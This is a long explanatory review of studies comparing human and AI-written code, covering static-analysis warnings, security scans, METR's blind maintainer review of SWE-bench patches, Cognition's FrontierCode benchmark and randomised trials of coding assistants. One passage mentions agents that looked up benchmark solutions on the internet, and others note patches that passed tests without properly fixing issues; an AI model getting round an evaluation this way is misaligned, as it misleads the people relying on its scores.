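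Each language has its own analysers with their own rules, so raw lists of warnings are hard to compare. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, sorted the rules with Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme that groups defects by the kind of change that would fix them. They used six of its types:

- Assignment: a value is missing, wrong or unused, as when code reads a variable before giving it a value.
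- Algorithm: the method needs reworking, for example because its branches are too tangled.
- Interface: the function deals wrongly with other code, such as by calling it without a required input.
- Checking: a check is missing or faulty, as when a program catches an error and then does nothing about it.
- Timing: parts of a program that run at the same time can interfere with each other.
- Function, class or object: the code is badly organised as a unit.

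The researchers left out rules about formatting, naming and documentation. Two of them classified the remaining rules separately and then settled their disagreements, but some choices are still debatable. For example, an unused parameter counts as an assignment defect in Python but as a function defect in the team's later study of C. The defect types are therefore more useful for comparing humans with models in one language than for comparing languages.

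### The same functions from people and three models

Cotroneo and colleagues used 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from nearly 17,000 public GitHub projects. They took each function's docstring, a short note on what the function does, and gave it as a prompt to three models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, April 2023 version) and the open models DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They then checked the Python code with Pylint and the Java code with PMD, a similar tool.

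*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026) is a larger study by the same team that adds 280,518 C functions from 17,139 GitHub projects. For the C functions only, the team replaced GPT-3.5 with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The Python and Java defect counts are the same as in the first study, so the second study doesn't independently confirm them.

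| Functions with at least one warning | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |

Neither the humans nor the models did consistently better. Qwen had the lowest share of defective code in Java and the highest in Python, while DeepSeek did worse than the humans in all three languages. Averages across the models can therefore be misleading. Cotroneo and colleagues report that the models produced, on average, about 22,000 more defective Java functions than the humans did, but DeepSeek accounts for all of that excess. ChatGPT produced about 2,000 more than the humans, and Qwen about 16,000 fewer.

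The table also understates warning rates for models that failed to produce usable code, because an empty answer gets no warnings. In C, 16% of Qwen's answers were empty or unparseable, compared with 4% of the human functions. Among the rest, about 55% of Qwen's functions had a warning, compared with 48% of the human ones, so the humans did better in C despite the apparent tie. Excluding unusable answers also raises DeepSeek's already high warning rate in Java, to 83%.

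The kinds of defect differed more consistently. Nearly half of the warnings on human Java code were in the algorithm category, most often for functions with too many branches. The models were more likely to leave inputs unused or to print debugging messages to the screen. In C, the analyser Clang-Tidy found about 17,000 unused parameters in the human functions, compared with 23,000 for gpt-oss, 53,000 for Qwen and 88,000 for DeepSeek, although the models worked from the same parameter lists.

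Improta and colleagues attribute the human pattern to mature projects, which accumulate special cases and complexity over time. That is plausible, but it also makes the comparison lopsided. The human-written Python and Java functions came from popular open-source projects, and many had probably been reviewed and revised, while the models' functions were first drafts. The programmers also knew the rest of their project, but a model had only a docstring of about 25 words and, in most cases, the line that names the function and its inputs.

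Human functions averaged 13 lines in Python, 14 in Java and 26 in C, about twice as long as the models'. Much of the difference is probably because the models had only the 25-word note to work from, and a person given only that might well have written something short too. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They didn't run any of the code, so they can't say how often the shorter functions still worked.

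### How one warning halved the human total

Pylint gave 429,247 warnings for the human Python code and 185,110 for ChatGPT's, but 202,259 of the human warnings were of one type, `protected-access`. Python programmers start a name with an underscore to signal that only code inside the same class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it) should use it. Pylint warns when other code uses such a name. Improta and colleagues note that experienced developers often do this on purpose. Without these warnings, the human total falls to about 227,000.

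Many of the 202,259 violations may not have applied to the original human code. A method can use its class's underscored names, but once a researcher copies it into a separate file, Pylint can't check it against the class and can report a violation that didn't exist in the project. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

A fair comparison should drop the same warning for everyone. ChatGPT's total then falls only slightly, to about 178,000, so the human code still has 28% more warnings. But the human functions are nearly twice as long. Based on the average lengths in the study, the human code has roughly 62 warnings per 1,000 lines and ChatGPT's has roughly 92. Human code can therefore look much worse, slightly worse or clearly better, depending on how the warnings are counted.

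None of the three counts is obviously the right one. Counting per function favors a model that leaves out necessary work, counting per line favors padding, and both treat a harmless underscore as equal to a serious logical error. The researchers inspected a random selection of warnings and found that the code did match the rules that flagged it, but this doesn't show that the code would ever have caused a problem.

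Removing the most common warning isn't always justified either. `unused-argument` makes up 37% of Qwen's Python warnings, with 213,264 cases to about 27,000 in the human code. The human-written functions used most of the inputs that Qwen ignored, so many of these warnings probably do indicate missing work.

### Command injection in Python, buffer overflows in C

For security, the team used Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns associated with known weaknesses.

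| Functions with at least one security finding | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Here the human code does better than every model in Python and Java, although Qwen nearly matches it in Python. The models' functions were also shorter, so their disadvantage per line is even larger. ChatGPT's Python had 13,419 findings of command injection, compared with 2,243 in the human code. Command injection is possible when a program builds an operating system command from text that an attacker may control. In Java, DeepSeek's most common weakness was writing sensitive information to log files, with 30,031 findings compared with 3,736 in the human code. DeepSeek also left in debugging code about nine times as often as the humans did. Developers tend to remove such code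 before they publish a project, so part of this gap may again come from comparing drafts with finished code.

The result seems to reverse in C. C programmers manage memory themselves, and a common mistake is the buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved. Human C code had 29,164 findings of this kind, while the models' code had between 14,231 and 22,454. The human code had 13,565 findings that Semgrep rates as most serious, more than twice as many as the code from gpt-oss or Qwen.

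Code length explains most of that reversal. Based on the average lengths in the study, human C had about 1.8 serious findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. The models may have written less code that handles memory. Apart perhaps from a small advantage for gpt-oss, the C results don't show that they handled memory more carefully line by line.

### Shorter isn't always easier to maintain

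Small puzzles avoid some of these problems because the description contains everything the programmer needs and a computer can check the answer. Qt describes one such experiment, from Jamil, Abid and Shamail's paper *Can LLMs Generate Higher Quality Code Than Humans?* (2025). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 164 Python problems in OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark and compared the answers with the benchmark's hand-written solutions. The most detailed of their three prompts also asked for efficient, readable and secure code.

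The human solutions pass the benchmark's tests by design, so their lead over GPT-4 on correctness was nearly guaranteed. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4 got 21 of the 164 problems wrong, or 13%. Its correct answers used fewer lines than the human solutions in about 47% of cases, had less branching in 34%, used fewer distinct symbols in 39%, and scored better on cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is to follow, in 46%.

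The published shares don't show whether GPT-4 or the human won more often on any of the four measures, because ties are likely in functions of a few lines. Qt objects that if GPT-4's code was shorter in 47% of cases, the human's must have been shorter in the other 53%, but that holds only if there were no ties.

The researchers also used the maintainability index, which combines several such measurements into one score. Improta and colleagues show why the index is a poor guide: its formula uses a function's length, branching and number of symbols, so it favours short functions. Deleting a necessary check on a customer's input would raise the score. Code from every model in their study scored higher than the human code in every language, by 7 to 10 points on average.

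Merkel and Dörpinghaus (2026), in *The transformative potential of AI in software engineering*, compared GPT-4o's Python programs with solutions by users of LeetCode, a website for practising programming puzzles, often for job interviews. GPT-4o's code was significantly better in code quality, understandability and running time. It had no significant advantage in memory use, which the researchers hadn't expected.

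They also found that GPT-4o struggled with problems that weren't in its training data, so some of its advantage may come from having seen good answers to the same puzzles. LeetCode users also may not represent typical developers. Some are students, and people practising for interviews have little reason to make their code easy for a colleague to change. The result is good evidence that a 2024 model could write tidier puzzle solutions than the site's users, but weaker evidence about professional work.

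### Veracode's tests of newer models

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Veracode, the security company whose 56% pass rate came up earlier, tests much newer ones. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security. The function can be completed in a safe or an unsafe way, and Veracode's own scanner checks which one the model used.

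In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that the average pass rate had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) broke down the results for the 18 models:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
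| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

SQL injection is the flaw in the earlier database example, where a customer's name could change the meaning of a query. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as code in somebody else's browser. In log injection, text from a user reaches a log file unfiltered, which can let an attacker forge entries. Avoiding the flaws in the first two rows mostly requires choosing a safe, standard method, which models usually do. Log injection is harder to avoid because the programmer has to trace where text came from and where it will end up.

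Vonk points out that the average may have risen from 56% to 62% because stronger models joined the list, as Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. The top score has barely changed in a year. The October announcement compares 73% with a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn.

The averages are also inconsistent. Vonk calculated that the October results average 62% across the models but 50% across the four types of flaw and 53% across the four languages. If each pairing of language and flaw still has five tasks, those averages should be about the same. The spring figures have the same problem, with a headline figure of 55% and an average of 49% across the types of flaw. Veracode may be weighting the results in some reasonable way, but Vonk found no explanation in the October post.

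Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits when customers believe that AI's code needs checking. This is a reason to want the weighting explained, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The test has no human control group, so it can't show whether people would do better. Veracode acknowledges that tracing data through a program is hard for people too. Developers given the same comments might also do badly on log injection, as Naiakshina's students did on password storage.

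The scanner also analyzes only a small piece of a program. If a function writes a user's name to a log, another part of a real application might already have removed anything dangerous from the name. Some of the failures in both AI and human code may therefore be harmless in practice.

### A 2026 model against the human originals

Improta and colleagues compared one recent model's code with human code. They collected 27,346 difficult tasks from their data. A task counted as difficult if at least two of the older models each wrote code for it that drew three or more warnings or security findings, with at least one type in common. They then gave 600 of these tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, with one attempt at each and no extra instructions.

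| Share of functions | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python: any defect warning | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Java: any defect warning | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| C: any defect warning | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Python: any security finding | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java: any security finding | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C: any security finding | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's code had about as many warnings for ordinary defects as the human code, 933 compared with 947. The difference in length matters much less this time, because Claude's functions were 95% to 99% as long as the human ones in Python and Java and 79% as long in C. The warnings were also spread across the types in much the same way. Claude's code mostly lacked the unused inputs and empty scaffolding found in the older models' code.

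About two thirds of Claude's functions had a defect warning, but so did almost two thirds of the human functions. The researchers take Claude's rate as confirmation that the risks extend to newer models. However, their choice of tasks also put AI at a disadvantage, because they picked ones that earlier models had done badly on without requiring the human versions to have done badly too. Roughly matching the human rate under those conditions is a fairly good result for Claude, at least as far as an analyser can measure.

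On security, however, Claude's code had more findings than the human code in all three languages, but the difference was clearly significant only in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. In Python, 7.5% of Claude's functions had a serious finding, compared with 1.5% of the human ones. Command injection, a weakness of the older models, was again one of the main causes. A developer using Claude could have asked for secure code, or run a scanner and sent the findings back for correction. The test did not allow these steps, either of which might have closed some of the gap.

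## Blind review: which changes would maintainers accept?

Maintainers can judge whether a change suits a project, which an analyser can't do. METR asked four maintainers to review AI-written and human-written fixes without telling them which was which. The fixes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies often quote when they release a coding model.

### What SWE-bench Verified checks

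SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature, which a human contributor later resolved with a pull request. An agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. An automated grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already passed on the old code and are used to check whether the patch has broken anything.

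Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the hidden test uses 29 February 2024. A patch that handles leap years properly will pass, but so will one that adds a special case for 2024. A correct patch can also fail if, say, the test requires a particular error message that the issue never mentioned. The "Verified" in the name refers to a human check that removed many of the tests that could reject correct patches.

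By June 2026, the top score had reached 95%, according to Digital Applied (2026). By then OpenAI no longer trusted the benchmark, partly because the issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of their tests require details the task doesn't state, and others let incomplete fixes pass. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

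OpenAI says many of these faults arise because such benchmarks reuse tests from old pull requests. Contributors wrote those tests to check one specific change, so they weren't designed to pass every good solution or fail every bad one.

### METR's blind review

In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that their projects had merged. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

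The maintainers worked in a private copy of each project on GitHub. METR asked them to review each patch as they normally would and either accept it or request changes. The maintainers knew that some patches were written by humans and others by AI, but not which were which. Hiding the authorship matters because reviewers may judge code differently when they believe AI wrote it.

Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed. METR counted any patch that failed the grader as one maintainers would reject, and used the 31 failed patches to check this assumption. These patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

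The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all had passed the tests and been merged into the projects years earlier. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score to expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its scaled score would be 34 / 68, or 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

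After this scaling, the models' average acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their average automated score. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and had its patch accepted by maintainers on about 23%. Of the patches that passed the tests, maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of those written by AI and 68% of those written by humans.

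The 68% rests on only 47 patches, so chance alone could have moved it by about 13 points in either direction. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get a scaled score of 62% if the true human rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The average AI patch would still be behind the average human patch either way.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

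### Why maintainers turned patches down

When a maintainer requested changes to a patch, the main reason they gave was that it didn't resolve the issue properly, broke other code, or worked but was badly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some patches passed every test but still had bugs that a maintainer could see.

METR also converted both kinds of score into 50% time horizons.

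| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough estimates because most of the issues would take a person a similar time, and METR had to extrapolate well beyond that. Small differences within the last column therefore mean little, but the difference between the last two columns is much more reliable.

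The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 was still an improvement, because on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the only complaint about Opus 4 was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse.

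GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 would score nearly the same on a benchmark that only runs tests, and the scores would not reflect most of the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

It is less clear whether the gap between automated test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

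### One attempt against finished work

METR warns against reading the comparison as a contest between humans and AI, since the conditions were unequal. Each model had one attempt at each issue and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas the human patches were finished work. Reviewers routinely request changes, and an agent can respond to those requests too. METR thinks better instructions alone might fix many of the problems with quality and conventions.

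The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, a system that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, but they couldn't run anything themselves. Normally, these checks would have caught some style faults before a maintainer looked at the code, and the agent could have corrected them.

Maintainers may also have identified the source of some patches, even though it was hidden. They could have recognised an old patch that the project had merged, or guessed from a patch's style that it came from AI. If they recognised human patches and went easier on them, the human acceptance rate is too high.

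Two other choices favoured the AI. METR deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, and it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a real project would often reject a change without them.

Maintainers turned down almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Most of these disagreements were probably about small things. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. Opinions differ on finishing touches, and a project's standards can change over the years.

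Strictness about finishing touches doesn't explain the AI's lower scores. METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores.

The study's most serious limitation is the age of its models. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed it. The evidence on those newer models comes from a benchmark designed to spell out maintainers' standards in advance.

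### How FrontierCode turns a maintainer's standards into rules

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because the agent is supposed to infer some of the maintainer's requirements from the surrounding code.

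For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the fault. Other rules limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. For qualities such as readability, a language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written description of good code.

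Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocker, and the other three earn 80%, 90% and 100%. Its pass rate is 60%, because three of the five attempts passed every blocker, and its score is 54%, the average of all five results.

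The two figures are usually close. Cognition reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of tasks, so patches that cleared the blockers must have earned about 93% of the available marks on average. Nearly all of the model's lost marks came from blockers rather than minor complaints about style.

A blocker can still be a matter of style, however. In one task, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for every warning that the program prints. Some warnings are several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled them in the first way shown here, while the maintainer required the second:

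```cpp
// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may stop working.\n";

// The maintainer's way
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently sends its output to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. No test of the program's current behaviour could therefore reveal the difference between them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, Claude's version would send the first line of each warning to the file while the rest still appeared on the screen.

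The maintainer has a point, since the new function was meant to send all warnings through one place. But the patch gets a zero, the same as one that doesn't work at all, for a fault that a reviewer could point out in one sentence and an agent could fix in a minute. Plenty of working developers might have written the patch the same way, especially since the later lines don't begin with "warning".

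In FrontierCode, the maintainers write the rules but don't read each patch, so it isn't a blind review in METR's sense. Applying the same rules to every patch removes the risk that a reviewer will recognise a patch's author. But a good solution can fail if the rubric's writer didn't foresee it. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the maintainers write valid alternative solutions and check that they passed. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't be trained on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the rubrics.

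### Three versions, three scales

Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (Cognition's "Main" set), and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 46.5% for Opus 4.8 on the Main set of version 1.1. That is 12 points higher than the same model's score about a month earlier, so the increase must come from changes to the test or to how Cognition ran it. One known change is that the new version gives zero to agents that looked up a solution on the internet (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

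| Model | Version 1.0, Main | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 38.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 50.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 54.6% | 45.5% |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because each column reports a different test. The 11-point difference between Opus 4.8's original 34.3% and Opus 5.5's 45.5% on version 2.0 therefore doesn't measure improvement. On version 1.1, which all three models took, Opus 5.5 scored 8 points more than Opus 4.8 and 16 points more than Opus 4.7, so newer models have become better at meeting these maintainers' standards.

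Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is harder than the previous version. It has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions, which show what a good answer looks like, change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part nearby has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, because it trains its own models and ranks them on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used version 1.1 to advertise a model that came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Pan and colleagues also wrote that the same principles of good engineering guided both the benchmark and the training of their models, which may have given those models an advantage. But Cognition then published a harder version, 2.0, that made SWE-2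 look much worse. Among the eight models Cognition compares on both versions, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Cognition's decision to publish this makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, but the drop suggests that version 1.1 overstated SWE-2's ability.

### What would a typical developer score?

Cognition doesn't appear to have published a human score, so it's unclear whether 45.5% is poor by human standards. Its researchers solved a random selection of the original tasks themselves, which could have provided a human score, but Lu and colleagues mention this only as a check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair.

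The human code behind the tasks might not get full marks either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and its audits often found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases. In one task, an AI agent helping with the audit found a security hole in the merged code. Cognition doesn't say how many of the original changes would have failed a blocker, but the benchmark's standards are evidently stricter than those some of these well-run projects applied to their human contributors.

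The human baseline in METR's study consists of patches that the projects had already accepted, so it doesn't represent the typical developer. It leaves out contributors whose pull requests were rejected or who gave up halfway. A fair trial would pay ordinary professionals who had never worked on scikit-learn to fix the same issues, allow them one submission each, and mix their patches in with the AI's. Their acceptance rate would probably be below 68%, since they wouldn't know the project's conventions and would get no comments to learn from. It is hard to guess whether it would also be below the AI patches' rate of about 40%.

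The fall in rejections from one model generation to the next therefore can't show whether or when AI overtook the typical developer. It does show that models have improved at things tests miss, and that their remaining faults have shifted from code that doesn't work towards code that doesn't fit the project, which is also a common fault in newcomers' code. On a first attempt in an unfamiliar project, the best models of late 2026 probably produce mergeable code at least as often as a typical developer would. They are much less likely to match developers working on code they have maintained for years.

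## Randomised experiments with developers who use AI assistants

Developers who use AI often edit the generated code and throw some of it away, so another way to judge AI's effect is to compare the code developers produce with and without an assistant.

In a randomised trial, researchers set everyone the same tasks and randomly decide who gets the AI assistant. The two groups then differ in skill and care only by chance, and such differences tend to shrink as more people take part. Comparing existing code instead would be misleading. For example, if developers let AI write simple web forms but wrote the payment code themselves, the AI-assisted code would have fewer bugs even if AI made no difference, because forms are easier. The comparison would also be unfair if beginners used AI more than experts did.

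### Five security tasks at Stanford

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial of this kind. The researchers gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and had 14 others work without it. Both groups could search the internet. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals.

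The participants had up to two hours for a series of short tasks. They had to encrypt text, sign a message digitally, open files only from one permitted folder, add a student to a database and, in the language C, print a number with commas. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
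|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Digital signature | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted folder | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Number with commas | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to classify. Over all five tasks, 39% of the answers written with AI were insecure, compared with 26% of those written without it. The 21% for the database task comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 7%. The difference on that task is statistically significant only with the lower figure.

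On the database task, the assistant often built the query by joining pieces of text, the same flaw that made the ten-line function break on the name O'Brien. On the folder task, it often checked only that the file's path began with `/safedir`. A path like `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check but leads outside the folder.

The participants also rated how secure their answers were, and the group with AI gave higher average ratings on every task. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without, but the group without AI had only two such participants.

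The trial was small. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for factors such as programming experience, the effect of AI on security had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Codex probably made the code of these programmers, who were mostly students, less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, and Codex is now many generations old.

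### Security trials with other assistants

Other trials haven't found the same harm. In *Lost at C* (2022), published a few months before the Stanford paper, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C. Those who used a weaker version of Codex produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Asare and colleagues later tested GitHub's assistant, Copilot, with 25 students and professionals. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Copilot users wrote more secure code on harder problems, but that Copilot had no effect on easier ones.

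Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment of their own, mostly with freelancers. They assigned developers to use no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, and asked them to build sign-up and login pages and a list of links for each user. A program earned one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. Working programs scored 1.81 on average without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI narrowly missed statistical significance.

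Password storage improved most, with about 40% of the working programs written without AI storing passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with Gemini. But around 95% of programs in both conditions let another website send commands as a logged-in user. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the 189 people who completed the study because they hadn't kept to their assigned tools. Such exclusions can make the groups less alike, so the small advantage for Gemini is uncertain.

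In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional freelancers do one Java task with Copilot and another without it, randomly choosing which task each did with Copilot. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. The harder task was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Of the developers who used Copilot for this task, 91% got it working, compared with 45% of those who didn't. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without it.

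None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that security would count. Because no program was fully secure, that standard can't show which group did better, but the number of programs with each kind of mistake also barely differed between the groups.

Most of the developers still thought their code was secure. On the Gmail task, only two of the 22 who used Copilot said their solution was insecure, compared with five of the 22 who worked without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI may add to false confidence about security, as the Stanford results suggested, but plenty of developers were falsely confident without it.

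### What GitHub counted as an error

In 2024, GitHub, which sells Copilot, published a randomised trial that covered functional correctness and readability rather than security. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and asked them to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. Ten tests checked whether the code worked. GitHub received 202 valid submissions, 104 from developers with Copilot.

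Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of developers had passed without Copilot, for example, about 61% would have passed with it. The original figure was 56% (Visual Studio Magazine, 2024), but GitHub revised its results after finding that one submission was invalid.

Developers whose own code had passed every test then reviewed other submissions without knowing whether the author had used Copilot. They found an average of 4.63 "code errors" in each Copilot submission and 5.35 in each of the others. The term is misleading, because GitHub counted things like unclear names, long lines, repeated code and missing documentation, and left out faults that stop code from working. GitHub also presented the result as 13.6% more lines of code per error, which sounds like a bigger improvement than it is, since the difference was less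 than one error per submission of about 85 lines. Reviewers' ratings for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness were only 2% to 4% higher with Copilot.

According to Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?*, Dan Cîmpianu, a developer in Romania, objected that the task was simple, that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training, and that the reviews weren't rigorous enough. The first two objections limit how widely the result applies, but help with ordinary web code is still useful because typical developers write a lot of it.

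GitHub says that each submission had at least ten reviewers, but it reports only 1,293 reviews, enough for at most 129 of the 202 submissions. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the reviewed submissions from each group may not be comparable. The test results are therefore better evidence for Copilot than the readability results, which were modest anyway.

### Extending a stranger's code

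Whereas GitHub's reviewers judged maintainability by reading the code, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested it by having developers change code that others had written. Their experiment ran in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a recipe website written in Java, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI.

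| Result of the second phase | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of code that the tests ran | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code has features that make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested branches. It is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

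None of the differences was statistically significant. The time results were compatible with AI-assisted code saving the next developer 90 minutes or adding 38 minutes to their work. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase, enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but got 75. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect on maintainability, but it could have missed a moderate one in either direction.

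Random assignment also covered only the second phase. In the first, the developers who used AI were people who already liked working with it, and they included more Java beginners. This may have counted against the AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues allowed for the first developer's Java skill in a further analysis, which estimated how much AI use and skill each affected the second developer's results:

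| Difference in the first developer | Second developer's time | Final CodeHealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual AI user working with AI, compared with a developer of equal skill working without it | 13% less (46% less to 33% more) | 0.10 higher (0.02 to 0.19) |
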